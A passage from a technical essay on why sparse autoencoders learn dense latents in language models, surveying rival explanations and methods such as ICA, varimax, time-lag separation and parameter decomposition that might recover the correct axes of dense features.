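Researchers have also found dense latents whose meanings don't fit the six classes. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* mentions dense latents that are active on numeric data. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) describes a search for latents that are active on more than 10% of tokens in at least one language's text and are specific to that language. Such a latent could be dense in Turkish and rarely active in other languages. If the training text mixes languages, the latent is off most of the time, so sparsity can fix the direction of its axis. Density measured on one kind of text may therefore overstate how freely an axis can rotate.

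The dense units that are easiest to interpret come from transcoders, a method related to sparse autoencoders. A transcoder is a sparse network that predicts a feedforward layer's output from that layer's input, instead of reconstructing its own input. In a cross-layer transcoder, which Anthropic describes in *Circuit Tracing: Revealing Computational Graphs in Language Models*, each latent reads from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the outputs of all later feedforward layers.

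In an informal note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Brian Chen and Josh Batson inspected the ten densest of a cross-layer transcoder's 30 million latents. They found plausible interpretations for six. Many of these were low-level. One responded to content words, one to newlines, one to commas, and two to whether a sentence was likely to end. Chen and Batson had expected a dictionary of this size to split such broad latents into many rarer ones. Because it hadn't, they suspected that all ten had some interpretable role.

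Unlike dense latents in autoencoders, these transcoder latents did not form antipodal pairs. The latents for content words, newlines and commas had cosine similarities of about 0.5 with one another. Even the two latents with the most opposite meanings, one for places where a sentence is unlikely to end and one for places where it could end, had a cosine similarity of only −0.14. According to the note, antipodal pairs need not appear in transcoders, because the two latents in a pair would have to produce opposite effects on later layers.

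Chen and Batson suggest something close to the linear combination hypothesis for the four latents they could not interpret. These latents may span part of a more interpretable subspace, "perhaps collaborating to implement a higher-rank transformation". An always-on latent reads the activation along one direction e and writes the result along another direction d. Apart from a constant, this multiplies the activation by the matrix deᵀ. Several such latents together multiply it by DEᵀ, where the columns of D and E are their decoder and encoder vectors. An invertible matrix A can change the axes without changing the result, since (DA⁻¹)(AEᵀ) = DEᵀ, so always-on latents in transcoders have the same freedom to choose axes as in autoencoders. Chen and Batson did not test whether this freedom explains the four uninterpreted latents, and ten latents from one transcoder are a small sample.

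### From meanings to axes

The interpretable latents are evidence against complete mixing, in which the axes rotate freely throughout the dense subspace. By the calculation in the previous section, a random rotation in 20 dimensions leaves fewer than 1% of latents with a cosine similarity above 0.7 to any original axis. Even a handful of latents close to true features would be very unlikely under such a rotation. The entropy pair is probably the best candidate for this evidence, since the alphabet latents are sparse enough for the sparsity penalty to have aligned them.

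A latent could still mix features within a small group. The most likely mixtures are two pairs of closely related features, sentence position with paragraph position and content words with proper nouns. A latent that blended either pair would still have a recognisable meaning and could easily pass a test designed for only one of the two features.

A latent may be unexplained because it is a mixture, because it is noise, because its meaning depends on context, or because nobody has tried the right test. The unexplained latents are therefore not evidence for mixing. Latents in the quasi-nullspace, for example, are hard to interpret from the tokens that activate them, and the tokens they promote are mostly rare fragments that the model barely saw in training. If Sun and colleagues had looked only at activating and promoted tokens, they would not have explained the pair of latents that regulates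 confidence.

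## Rival explanations of dense latents

The linear combination hypothesis has at least four rivals as an explanation for the dense latents that nobody has been able to interpret. These explanations differ on what the dense subspace contains, and therefore on whether a better method could find the right axes for it.

| Explanation | What the dense subspace contains | Does it have correct axes? |
|---|---|---|
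| Linear combination hypothesis | A few dense, interpretable features | Yes, one per feature |
| Training artifact | Nothing that requires dense latents | No |
| Noisy aggregates | Many rare features | Yes, but more of them than dimensions |
| Multi-dimensional variable | One variable with several coordinates | No |
| Context-dependent registers | Whatever the text is currently about | Possibly, but without fixed topics |

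### Training artifacts

Dense latents might come from the autoencoder's loss or its optimizer. Training seems unlikely to produce them from nearly any data, because they almost disappeared when Sun and colleagues removed the dense subspace and retrained. The loss could still have a smaller role. The activations may contain something worth reconstructing in those directions, and the loss may lead the autoencoder to use a few very active latents for it instead of many rare ones.

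In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind explained how the L0 penalty of a JumpReLU autoencoder allows dense latents. Averaged over tokens, the penalty is λ times the sum of the latents' densities, so it depends on their average density, not their spread. Training therefore favours one dense latent over many rare ones with the same total density whenever the dense one reduces the error more. A similar argument applies to TopK, where k fixes the same sum.

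To remove dense latents, they added a penalty proportional to the square of each latent's density. The total penalty on a latent with density p is λ(p + p²/p₀), where p₀ is the density at which the new term equals the original one. If p₀ is 0.1, a latent active on one token in a thousand is penalized only 1% more than before, but a latent active on 40% of tokens is penalized five times as much. They also considered penalizing the square alone. For a given average density, this minimizes the spread of the densities, and it penalizes rare latents so little that the very rare ones disappear along with the very dense ones.

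They trained autoencoders with about 131,000 latents on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The new penalty largely eliminated dense latents without noticeably changing the distribution of the other latents' densities. Reconstruction at a given L0 was slightly worse than with the standard penalty, but compared favourably with TopK and Gated autoencoders.

The new penalty's effect on interpretability was less clear. To score a latent, a language model described it from examples and then used the description to estimate how strongly the latent responded to other text. The score was the rank correlation between the estimates and the true values. Average scores showed no clear pattern when every latent counted equally. Weighted by density, they tended to be higher for the new penalty than for the standard one, though Gated autoencoders seemed to do best at low L0. Some high-frequency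 latents remained under the new penalty and were interpretable.

These results do not establish what happened to the latents that disappeared. If they carried little information, the autoencoder may have dropped them. Some may have survived in reduced form, because in this method the penalty trains only the thresholds. With the new term, a latent's weakest activations have to reduce the error by λ(1 + 2p/p₀) instead of λ. If p₀ is 0.1, this is 9λ for a latent with density 0.4. Such a latent could keep its direction, lose its weaker activations and no longer count as dense.

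Smith and colleagues themselves raised a third possibility, that the penalty splits a dense latent into several rarer ones that are just as hard to interpret. Splitting would lower the penalty. With p₀ at 0.1, the penalty is 2λ for one latent with density 0.4, 0.8λ in total for four with density 0.1, and 0.44λ in total for forty with density 0.01. The autoencoder can split a dense feature by dividing the tokens according to some other property, for instance with one latent for the feature in computer code and another for the same feature in dialogue. It can't divide the feature's own values into intervals, because a latent has a threshold but no upper limit.

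The commenter who suggested that these latents might be basis directions for dense subspaces also objected that the penalty was ad hoc. The commenter argued that an L0 penalty has a rationale because it relates to how briefly one can describe the activations, but that nothing comparable explains why the spread of the densities should matter. One of the researchers replied that something pathological was quite plausibly happening, and that they would probably have checked further if they had been continuing their work on sparse autoencoders. Another reply defended ad hoc training methods on the grounds that they have often worked well in machine learning when the evaluation measures what people care about. The commenter accepted this but doubted that automated interpretability scores measure what people care about.

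Their disagreement is therefore about how to interpret the score. If the penalty splits a single dense feature of the model into a code latent and a dialogue latent, each is easier to describe than the original, so the score rises. In that case, a higher score is no evidence that the dense latents were artifacts. Sun and colleagues argue that their findings challenge such attempts to remove dense latents. Their co-author Senthooran Rajamanoharan also helped develop the penalty.

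### Sums of rare features

A model may have many more features than the autoencoder has latents. A latent that responds to many of the leftover features will be active often, even if each feature is rare. For example, a latent that responds to 360 independent features, each active on 0.1% of tokens, will be active on about 30% of tokens, and the examples that activate it will have no common theme. Sun and colleagues suspect that some dense latents are noisy aggregates of this kind, and they regard distinguishing them from true dense features as an open problem.

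Two papers by David Chanin show why an autoencoder mixes features that it can't represent separately. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) first trained an autoencoder with one latent on data with two perpendicular features. Feature 1 was on 25% of the time. When feature 2 was independent of feature 1, the latent learned only feature 1. When feature 2 occurred only alongside feature 1, in a fifth of the cases where feature 1 was on, the latent's direction also included feature 2, with about a quarter of feature 1's weight.

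We can reproduce that quarter with a short calculation. Suppose the encoder and decoder share one direction, which is tilted by an angle θ from feature 1 towards feature 2. If only feature 1 is on, the squared error is sin²θ. If both are on, it is 1 − sin 2θ. Feature 1 is on alone 20% of the time and with feature 2 another 5%, so the average error is

0.2 sin²θ + 0.05(1 − sin 2θ).

This has a minimum of 0.038 at about θ = 13°, compared with 0.050 for the pure direction. At that angle the latent contains 0.24 times as much of feature 2 as of feature 1. The mixture is wrong on every example, but it avoids the large error that the pure direction makes when both features are on.

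The paper calls this effect hedging. It comes from the reconstruction error and gets worse in narrower autoencoders, whereas absorption comes from the sparsity penalty and gets worse in wider ones. A stronger L1 penalty prevented hedging when the two features were only weakly correlated, but not when one occurred only with the other or when they tended not to occur together. In the last case, the latent included a negative component of feature 2. With a second latent, the autoencoder recovered both of the correlated features.

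To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 new latents to a trained autoencoder and continued training. If an old latent had contained part of a feature that now had its own latent, the old latent's decoder vector should move along the new latent's direction. The researchers subtracted the movement along 64 random directions. To isolate the effect of the new latents, they also trained a copy without them on the same text. In Gemma 2 2B, hedging was far stronger in autoencoders with 4,096 latents or fewer than in larger ones, but it was still present at 65,536.

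An autoencoder can also have enough latents but be allowed to use too few at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built data from five perpendicular features, each active 40% of the time, so that two were active on average. One feature was positively correlated with each of the other four. A BatchTopK autoencoder with an average of two active latents recovered all five features perfectly. When they lowered the average to 1.8 and started training from this correct solution, the autoencoder moved away from it, and the latents for the other four features each took on part of the feature correlated with them. The features did not mix when they were uncorrelated. When the average fell below 1.7, the latents barely resembled the features.

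As in hedging, the cause is that one latent has to stand in for two features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when the limit on active latents is too low, the correct solution is not even a local minimum of the error. In a larger model with 50 features, of which 11 were active on average, they allowed only five active latents. The trained autoencoder had a squared error of 2.73, lower than the 4.88 of one built from the true features. Every latent mixed features, and the latents for the most frequent features did so the most. When they allowed 18, the autoencoder also mixed features, but many of its latents were still correct.

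Nobody knows the correct number of active latents for language models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate it from the decoder vectors, which should overlap more when they contain parts of the same features. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the overlap rose sharply when the average number of active latents fell below about 200. Small sets of latents also worked best as classifiers at roughly that number. Many public autoencoders average fewer than 100 active latents. The estimate conflicts with Anthropic's 2024 advice to deal with dense latents by training sparser autoencoders. If the estimate is right, sparser training may reduce the number of dense latents but mix the features in the remaining latents.

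Neither study was designed to explain dense latents. In most of their experiments, the latents still mainly track one feature and contain smaller amounts of others, which is much less extreme than a latent that sums hundreds of rare features. The five-feature experiment is also at least as consistent with the linear combination hypothesis as with its rival. Its features are active 40% of the time, which makes them dense by the usual definition, and the autoencoder learned mixtures of them because it could not activate enough latents. An autoencoder can therefore mix two dense features even when the right sparsity setting would have separated them.

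If dense latents were only leftovers, wider dictionaries should have fewer of them or make them less active. The transcoder that Chen and Batson examined had 30 million latents, and its densest ones were mostly interpretable. This is evidence against the leftover explanation for those latents, but it is weak evidence about the unexplained dense latents in Gemma 2 2B, where the autoencoders had about 16,000 latents and hedging was possible. Antipodal pairs are also inconclusive, because rare features that point in opposite directions along a line would need a latent for each direction.

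### Variables with no preferred axes

The dense subspace may have no correct axes, although the linear combination hypothesis assumes that it does. A compass bearing has two coordinates, but "north" and "east" are conventional, and any other perpendicular pair would describe it equally well. If a model represented something similar on every token, an autoencoder would have to learn some set of axes, but no set would be more correct than another.

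In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) make this idea precise. They define a feature as a function that assigns a vector, possibly with several coordinates, to each input on which the feature is active. A feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Otherwise it is irreducible. For example, a feature for a place's latitude and longitude would be reducible if the two are independent. A feature for dog breeds would also be reducible if each breed has its own direction, since a dog has only one breed.

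A circle is irreducible because no rotation of the axes makes its coordinates independent. For example, if a point lies on a circle of radius 1 and its first coordinate is 1, the second must be 0. A Gaussian cloud is reducible because some rotation always makes its coordinates independent. But if its variance is equal in every direction, every rotation does so, and the data give no reason to prefer one pair of axes. A dense subspace could therefore lack preferred axes either because it holds a single irreducible variable or because the values of its features are too evenly spread for their statistics to distinguish them. In the second case, the features could still be real if later layers read them separately.

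Engels and colleagues looked for irreducible features by grouping an autoencoder's latents by the similarity of their decoder vectors, reconstructing activations from one group at a time and testing the results. In GPT-2 they found the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century arranged in order around circles. They also found circles for days and months in Mistral 7B. Their interventions gave evidence that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to solve problems such as adding a number of days to a weekday.

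Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* points out that superposition explains why features have nearly perpendicular directions but not why Tuesday lies between Monday and Wednesday. The post also suggests that circles may be only the most visible examples of such structure, since two-dimensional shapes are easy to plot. It compares autoencoder training to clustering. If sentences with similar meanings had nearby activations, a sentence about blue boats would lie close to sentences about blue things and to sentences about boats. A clustering method would find "blue" and "boats", but these clusters would result from how the space was organised rather than being the units it was built from. The axes of a dense subspace could likewise be by-products.

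However, a wide autoencoder probably wouldn't represent an always-on circle with dense latents. Engels and colleagues argue that sparsity discourages using two axes, since both would have to be active almost everywhere on the circle. The autoencoder is more likely to learn many latents that each cover a short arc. If a circular variable is present on every token and its values are evenly spread, twenty latents with one active at a time can reconstruct 99% of its squared length. Each would have a density of 0.05, below the usual threshold. Covering a variable this way is feasible only in a few dimensions, so dense latents are more likely to come from variables with many coordinates.

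Weekdays are also a poor example of a dense feature, because most tokens have nothing to do with them. Engels and colleagues mention two closer examples from earlier work. In the first, GPT-2's learned position vectors form a helix, and every token has a position. Position increases steadily along the axis of the helix and goes round in circles in the plane perpendicular to it. A single dense subspace could thus contain both a direction that an autoencoder can correctly identify and a plane with no correct directions to find. In the second, a small transformer trained on artificial sequences represented its probabilities for the next token as a point in a fractal shape. A language model also makes a prediction at every token, so such a variable would be dense, but nobody has shown that dense latents represent one.

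More recently, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, questioned whether even the weekday circle is a continuous variable. They moved the activation at a weekday's token steadily around the circle in layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B and measured how the output changed. The output changed little near each weekday and quickly in between. The sensitivity of layer 28 to small changes in layer 2 also had seven minima, one at each weekday. Earlier studies had found low sensitivity around activations that occur naturally, so the result suggests that the model uses the seven points but not the arcs between them.

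There is little evidence that the arcs represent the time of day, although this would be a natural reading because late on Monday is close to Tuesday. Engels and colleagues had reported that the circle respects a continuous notion of time. Gupta and colleagues found that stating a clock time moved the activation around the circle by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring weekdays were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far as clock times did. Moving the activation along the circle had almost no effect on the hour that the model predicted, but an equally large movement off the circle, in the direction that separates late times from early ones, shifted the prediction by one to two hours. In ordinary web text, the activations formed seven clusters with little between them.

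If the circle is really seven separate states, it has seven preferred directions, one for each weekday. No pair of axes in the plane could match all seven, but an autoencoder with a latent for each day would describe them correctly. The circle would then be a set of rare features crowded into two dimensions, rather than the single variable without axes that it appeared to be. The same could be true of a dense subspace, and we can't tell from its shape alone. Gupta and colleagues also cite evidence that a model can represent a cyclic concept as a circle without using the circle in its computation.

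Both this explanation and the linear combination hypothesis are consistent with a subspace that stays the same across seeds while its axes change. They differ on whether anything outside the autoencoder, such as the directions that later layers read, distinguishes one set of axes from the others.

### Registers for the current topic

A direction could also have a fixed function but no fixed topic. Sun and colleagues suggest this for middle-layer dense latents whose meaning changes from document to document. They noticed that when the main topic or entity in a text changes, activity often switches from one latent of an antipodal pair to the other. They compare this to earlier findings about binding, a model's tracking of which attributes belong to which entity.

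In the casino article, a model using such a register might give tokens about the casino a positive value along some direction and tokens about the search for a buyer a negative one. At a later token with a positive value, attention could then pick out earlier tokens with the same sign and retrieve what the text said about the casino. In the next article, the direction would still separate two topics, but they would be different ones.

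If this is right, the autoencoder has found a true dense feature, and only the interpretability claim fails, as with the loop counter in Smith's essay on the strong feature hypothesis.

The steering experiments are the best evidence for registers, though a fixed mixture of ordinary features could produce the same results. Sun and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't easily rule out a general, abstract property that is hard to put into words. The evidence covers few latents, since no layer has more than three of the eleven most successful pairs.

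### Which explanations can hold together

The weak version of the artifact explanation is compatible with all the others, including the linear combination hypothesis, because it concerns only how the autoencoder divides what it represents among its latents. A penalty on squared densities could turn a pair of dense features, a circle or a register into rarer latents, and the drop in the number of dense latents would look the same in each case.

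Registers may also lack preferred axes. Suppose a model stores the current topic in several dimensions and gives each new topic an arbitrary vector there. If attention compares these vectors directly through dot products, applying the same rotation R to all of them doesn't change the results, since (Rx)·(Ry) = x·y for any two vectors x and y. Any set of axes would then work equally well, so an autoencoder would have no correct set to find. A register that other parts of the model read along one fixed direction would still have a correct axis.

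A single latent can likewise combine a true dense feature with noise from rare ones. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's toy data, the latents for the most frequent features were the most contaminated when the autoencoder was limited to too few active latents. A dense latent in a real autoencoder might mostly track position in the text but also contain small amounts of many features that correlate with position. Changing the axes within the dense subspace would not remove this noise if the rare features lie partly outside that subspace.

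Some of these explanations can't both be true of the same few dimensions. A plane can't consist of two separately meaningful dense features and also be a single variable with no preferred axes, at least if "feature" has the same sense in both descriptions. It also can't contain a few dense features if it contains only hundreds of rare ones. But a layer's dense subspace may have dozens of dimensions, and different explanations may hold in different ones.

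A mix of explanations seems more likely than a single one for all dense latents. At layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, some promote tokens with particular first letters and others lie partly in the quasi-nullspace, while the candidates for registers are in the middle layers. Smith and colleagues considered it possible that some dense latents are pathological and others legitimate, in which case a penalty on density alone would remove both. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found signs of a similar split within one autoencoder with an average of 750 active latents. Projections of activations onto its decoder vectors suggested that this number was too high for some latents and too low for others. An average over all the dense latents in a layer could therefore hide opposite results for different groups.

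## Other information that could fix the axes

When features are active on almost every token, reconstruction error and sparsity provide little information about their axes. A method that recovers the axes needs another assumption, such as one about how the features change over time or how the model uses them. Statisticians developed several of these assumptions for other kinds of data before language models existed.

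### Rotation in factor analysis

Psychologists met the same problem in the first half of the twentieth century. Factor analysis explains people's scores on many tests by a few underlying abilities, called factors. A test's loading on a factor measures how much that factor contributes to the score. If Λ is the table of loadings and f lists one person's abilities, the person's scores are Λf plus noise. For any rotation R, the loadings ΛR and the abilities Rᵀf give the same scores, since ΛRRᵀf = Λf. Rotating factors that are uncorrelated and have equal variance keeps them that way, so the correlations between test scores can't determine which set of factors is right.

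The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed looking for "simple structure", in which each test depends on only a few of the factors. In 1958 Henry Kaiser turned a version of this idea into varimax, a method that rotates the factors until the squared loadings on each one vary as much as possible. Suppose two vocabulary tests have a loading of 0.8 on a verbal factor and 0 on a numerical one, and two arithmetic tests have the reverse. The squared loadings on each factor are 0.64, 0.64, 0 and 0, with a variance of about 0.10. After a 45° rotation every squared loading is 0.32 and the variance is zero, so varimax would keep the original factors.

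Simple structure is sparsity in the loadings, so a factor can be present in every person and still have an identifiable axis. Verbal ability is an example, since everyone has some.

The closest counterpart of a test score in a language model is a single coordinate of the activation. Feature directions usually span many coordinates, so there is little reason to expect a feature to use only a few. More plausibly, each later part of the model, such as a neuron or an attention head, depends on only a few of the dense features. That simple structure could then fix the axes of features that are always active.

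Varimax keeps the factors perpendicular, so it can undo a rotation of all the axes together but can't correct the angles between them. Thurstone also allowed correlated factors, and later "oblique" methods search for them.

### Independent components

Independent component analysis (ICA) assumes that x = As, where the entries of s are statistically independent and the columns of A are their directions. *Exploring Intra and Inter-language Consistency in Embeddings with ICA* (2024) uses this model for word embeddings. To fit the model, ICA first whitens the data, rescaling it so that every direction has the same variance. This makes the directions of independent sources perpendicular even if they were not before, so only a rotation remains unknown. ICA then chooses the rotation whose coordinates are least Gaussian.

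The second step works because mixing independent variables brings them closer to a Gaussian. We can see this with excess kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are, which is zero for a Gaussian. If two independent variables have variance 1 and excess kurtosis κ, the mixture cos θ·s₁ + sin θ·s₂ has excess kurtosis

κ(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ).

At 45° the excess kurtosis is κ/2. It falls from 3 to 1.5 for Laplace variables and rises from −1.2 to −0.6 for uniform ones, so its absolute value is larger along the true axes in both cases. An L1 penalty favours the wrong axes for uniform variables, but ICA would find the right ones.

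In 1994 Pierre Comon proved that, without noise, the directions are identifiable up to order, sign and scale if the sources are independent and at most one is Gaussian. His proof uses Darmois and Skitovich's theorem that if two weighted sums of the same independent variables are themselves independent, every variable that appears in both sums must be Gaussian. Rotating the axes therefore makes the coordinates dependent unless the rotation mixes only Gaussian sources. The direction of a single Gaussian source is still identifiable because there is no other Gaussian source to mix it with. With two Gaussian sources of equal variance, no statistic computed from single tokens can distinguish one pair of perpendicular axes from another.

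Independence is a strong assumption for language. *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings* (2024) points out that components estimated by ICA are only approximately independent, because many real datasets are not sums of independent parts. Whitening also forces the components to be uncorrelated, so they can't match correlated features exactly. This mismatch is often small. If two features correlate at 0.4, each component can correlate at 0.98 with its own feature, but this falls to 0.85 if the features correlate at 0.9. A bigger problem is that the least Gaussian rotation may not be the closest one to the features when they depend on one another.

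Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, applied ICA to GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B, using a million activations per layer. Ordinary ICA software often failed to converge, succeeding on only 2 of GPT-2's 12 layers with its usual stopping rule. They raised this to 10 by scaling every activation to the same length and accepting a layer once 95% of its components had stabilised. Near-Gaussian dense features may be one cause of the failures, since rotating them among themselves would barely change the quantity that ICA maximises.

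Most of the components were interpretable. Annotators could label 142 of 150 randomly chosen components, 127 of them with high confidence. A second annotator wrote new test prompts for those 127 and judged 121 of the labels supported and the other six partly supported. Some components tracked position, including several in GPT-2 that indicated an early position in a document. Each component takes both positive and negative values, so one component can replace an antipodal pair.

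These results are less encouraging for dense features, because ICA has the strongest signal when a feature is rare. A feature that is simply on or off has an excess kurtosis of 95 at a density of 0.01, 5.1 at 0.1 and zero at about 0.21. Its values are still far from Gaussian at that density, so other measures can detect it, including the one Liu and Han used to fit their components. Components with lower kurtosis also tended to depend on more of the preceding text, which makes them harder to label from short examples.

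ICA also returns at most one component per dimension, 768 in GPT-2, which is far too few to cover all of a model's features. This limit would matter less if we applied ICA only to the dense subspace, where the linear combination hypothesis predicts as many dense features as dimensions. Rare features that lie partly in the same subspace would still add noise.

### Using the order of the tokens

Two Gaussian features that are inseparable at a single token may be separable if one changes faster than the other. In the 1990s, signal-processing researchers developed methods for this that use autocorrelation, the correlation between a signal and its own earlier values. These methods assume that the sources are uncorrelated with one another at every time lag, and that their autocorrelations differ at some lag.

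Suppose a and b are independent Gaussian signals with mean 0 and variance 1. The correlation between a and its value one token earlier is 0.9, and for b it is 0.1. An autoencoder learns axes rotated by 45°, so it sees

x₁ = (a + b)/√2 and x₂ = (a − b)/√2.

At any one token, x₁ and x₂ each have variance 1 and are uncorrelated, exactly like a and b. The difference appears when we compare neighbouring tokens:

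| | Original signals | Rotated signals |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of the first signal with its own previous value | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Correlation of the second signal with its own previous value | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Correlation of each signal with the other's previous value | 0 | 0.4 |

To recover a and b, we rotate the axes until the last row is zero. This is equivalent to finding the eigenvectors of the lagged correlation matrix, which has 0.5 on its diagonal and 0.4 off it. The eigenvectors are x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, with eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.1. If a and b both had an autocorrelation of 0.5, the last row would be zero for every rotation, and this lag would not help us find the axes.

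When the autocorrelations are close, even small sampling errors can rotate the estimated axes noticeably. An error of ε in the off-diagonal entry rotates them by about ε divided by the difference between the two autocorrelations. If that difference is 0.01, an error of 0.001, which is realistic for a million independent samples, would rotate the axes by about 6°. Successive tokens are not independent, so the real error would be larger.

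Position features seem well suited to this approach. Suppose sentences end at random every 20 tokens on average, and every third sentence ends a paragraph. At a lag of ten tokens, the autocorrelation is 0.60 for the distance from the last sentence break and 0.85 for the distance from the last paragraph break. Sun and colleagues suspected that these were among the features mixed together in single latents.

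The two distances also have a correlation of 0.33, which breaks one of the method's assumptions. The resulting error is small in this example, and each recovered signal would still correlate at 0.99 with the true one. We could avoid this error by fitting a matrix that predicts later activations from current ones. Each distance's expected future value depends only on its own current value, so the eigenvectors of that matrix would be exactly the true directions.

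Other dense features also differ in how quickly they change. Whether a token is a content word changes every few tokens, whereas a register for the current topic may hold its value for a paragraph. But two registers that change at the same rate would remain mixed. Autocorrelations in language models also depend on how far into the text a token is, so a method that assumes they are constant would have to use averages over positions.

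Standard sparse autoencoders don't use any of this information. Their training loss is a sum over separate tokens, so the order of the tokens doesn't affect it. Gerasimov and colleagues, for example, drew each training batch at random from a large store of activations.

### Separating slow from new content

In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2026) built an autoencoder that uses token order. They found that in both Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, much of an activation lies in the span of the activations before it. With 500 earlier tokens, the span accounted for up to 80% of the variance. By comparison, 500 random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space would capture about 22% of a typical vector's squared length.

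In the Temporal SAE, an attention layer predicts a list of latent values from the earlier tokens, and the decoder turns this list into a partial reconstruction. An ordinary sparse encoder then represents the remainder with a second list. Both lists use the same decoder, but the sparsity constraint applies only to the second, called the novel code. The first list, called the predictable code, can therefore be active on every token without a penalty.

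They trained it on Gemma 2 2B activations from a billion tokens. Its reconstruction error on web text matched that of a BatchTopK autoencoder. To see what each code represented, they split the activations into a slowly changing part and a quickly changing part with equal energy. They then compared the pattern of similarities between tokens in each part with that in each code.

| | Standard autoencoders | Predictable code | Novel code |
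|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the slow part | 0.35–0.37 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| Similarity to the fast part | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.75 |

The predictable code also grouped the tokens of a story by event, while standard autoencoders mostly grouped them by word.

This separates slow content from fast content rather than dense features from rare ones. A slow feature can be rare, such as one for Turkish text, and a dense feature can be fast, such as one for content words. This separation also doesn't fix the axes of the slow content, because the loss doesn't reward a predictable code for being sparse or otherwise distinctive.

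The shared decoder may help, though. A feature that is on for 90% of tokens, in runs averaging 180 tokens with gaps averaging 20, switches on or off at only 1% of tokens. If two independent features behaved like this, only one would switch at 99.5% of the tokens where either did, and the change in the activation at those tokens would point along a single true direction. Sparsity could therefore identify a dense feature from its changes, if the feature's strength stayed constant while it was on.

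A simpler design would add a small dense channel to an ordinary autoencoder:

x̂ = W_dec f + Uc + b_dec,

where c is a short list of values with no sparsity penalty and the columns of U span a subspace of perhaps fifty dimensions. This would remove one cause of skewed axes, absorption, because a free channel has no sparsity cost for a rare latent to save. The axes inside the channel would still be arbitrary, since nothing in the loss would penalise a rotation. The channel might also fill up with whichever directions reduced the error most, whether or not they were the dense features. The predictable code of the Temporal SAE is the nearest thing to such a channel among the methods described here.

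### Learning subspaces instead of directions

Another response is to stop requiring individual latents to be meaningful. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* replaces single latents with blocks, each of which has several decoder vectors. For each token, the encoder computes the norm of each block's values, keeps the s blocks with the largest norms and sets the others to zero. Each active block counts once toward s, however many of its dimensions are in use. A separate penalty on the singular values of each block's combined encoder and decoder matrix discourages the block from using more dimensions than it needs.

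The paper proves that if one feature fills a subspace evenly in all directions and a block is large enough to hold it, then, for a moderate penalty, the best solution puts the whole feature into one block. Any two best solutions differ only in which block they use and in a rotation inside the subspace. Data spread evenly in all directions has no preferred axes, but the axes can be rotated just as freely for any other data, because rotating a block's values and its decoder vectors together doesn't change the reconstruction, the penalty, or the length that decides whether the block is active.

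The block method explained 98.8% of the variance in GPT-2 with half as many training tokens as a standard autoencoder, which explained 99.1%. On a test that uses first-letter features, the block method reduced average absorption from 37.2% to 6.6%. The reduction on Mistral 7B was smaller, from 24.0% to 18.3%.

Blocks would probably handle a dense subspace poorly, because training would favor grouping unrelated features. Twenty features that are always on would take up twenty places if each had its own block, but only one if they shared a block of twenty dimensions. Even so, a researcher would not mistake the block's arbitrary axes for features, and could then apply ICA or a time-lag method inside it.

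### Pooling latents from many seeds

Gerasimov and colleagues combined autoencoders instead of changing the training loss. To build the dictionaries of reproducible latents mentioned earlier, they pooled the decoder vectors from runs with different seeds and removed near-duplicates (vectors with a cosine of at least 0.7 to one already kept). They then chose the 16,384 vectors that reappeared in the most runs. After only a modest number of runs, the result consisted mostly of stable latents. A dictionary built from the least reproducible vectors reconstructed activations much worse, even after brief training.

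Pooling can filter out latents that depend on the seed, but it can't find axes that no run has learned. Its effect on a dense subspace would depend on how many dimensions are free to rotate. In a plane covered by two perpendicular antipodal pairs, every latent would have a match in every other run, whatever its direction. Removing near-duplicates would leave between four and seven directions that would all appear stable but be arbitrary. In 20 dimensions, almost no latent would have a match in another run, so the method would discard most of the dense latents and rely on the later training to restore them.

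### Using the model's weights

All of these methods analyse activations. The model's weights provide a different kind of evidence, because they determine which directions later layers read. Parameter decomposition tries to break the weights into parts that each do one job.

Dan Braun and colleagues introduced the first method of this family, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition, in 2025. It learns a set of components that add up to the network's weights, and trains them so that only a few matter for any one input. According to *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), the method recovered the known mechanisms of toy models only within a very narrow range of settings, and users had to choose in advance how many components should be active. Its successor, also called Stochastic Parameter Decomposition, learns to predict which components each input needs. It also uses simpler parts,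 called rank-one subcomponents, according to *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025).

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended this approach to a complete language model, though a small one, with four layers and 67 million parameters. They write each weight matrix as a sum

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Subcomponent i reads the activation along vᵢ and writes the result along uᵢ. For every token, a second network estimates each subcomponent's causal importance, a number between 0 and 1. If the importance is 0, removing the subcomponent, wholly or partly, should not change the model's output. Training tests this by weakening the unimportant subcomponents in random combinations and in combinations chosen to change the output as much as possible. It also penalises total importance, so that each token needs as few subcomponents as possible.

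The penalty is still a form of sparsity, but it applies to what the model uses at a token, not to what is present there. The restaurant reviews from earlier, with opinions of the food (f) and the service (s) present at every token, show why this matters. Suppose one weight matrix reads both f + s, for the star rating, and f − s, for the word "but", and writes the results along u₁ and u₂. Since

(f + s)u₁ + (f − s)u₂ = f(u₁ + u₂) + s(u₁ − u₂),

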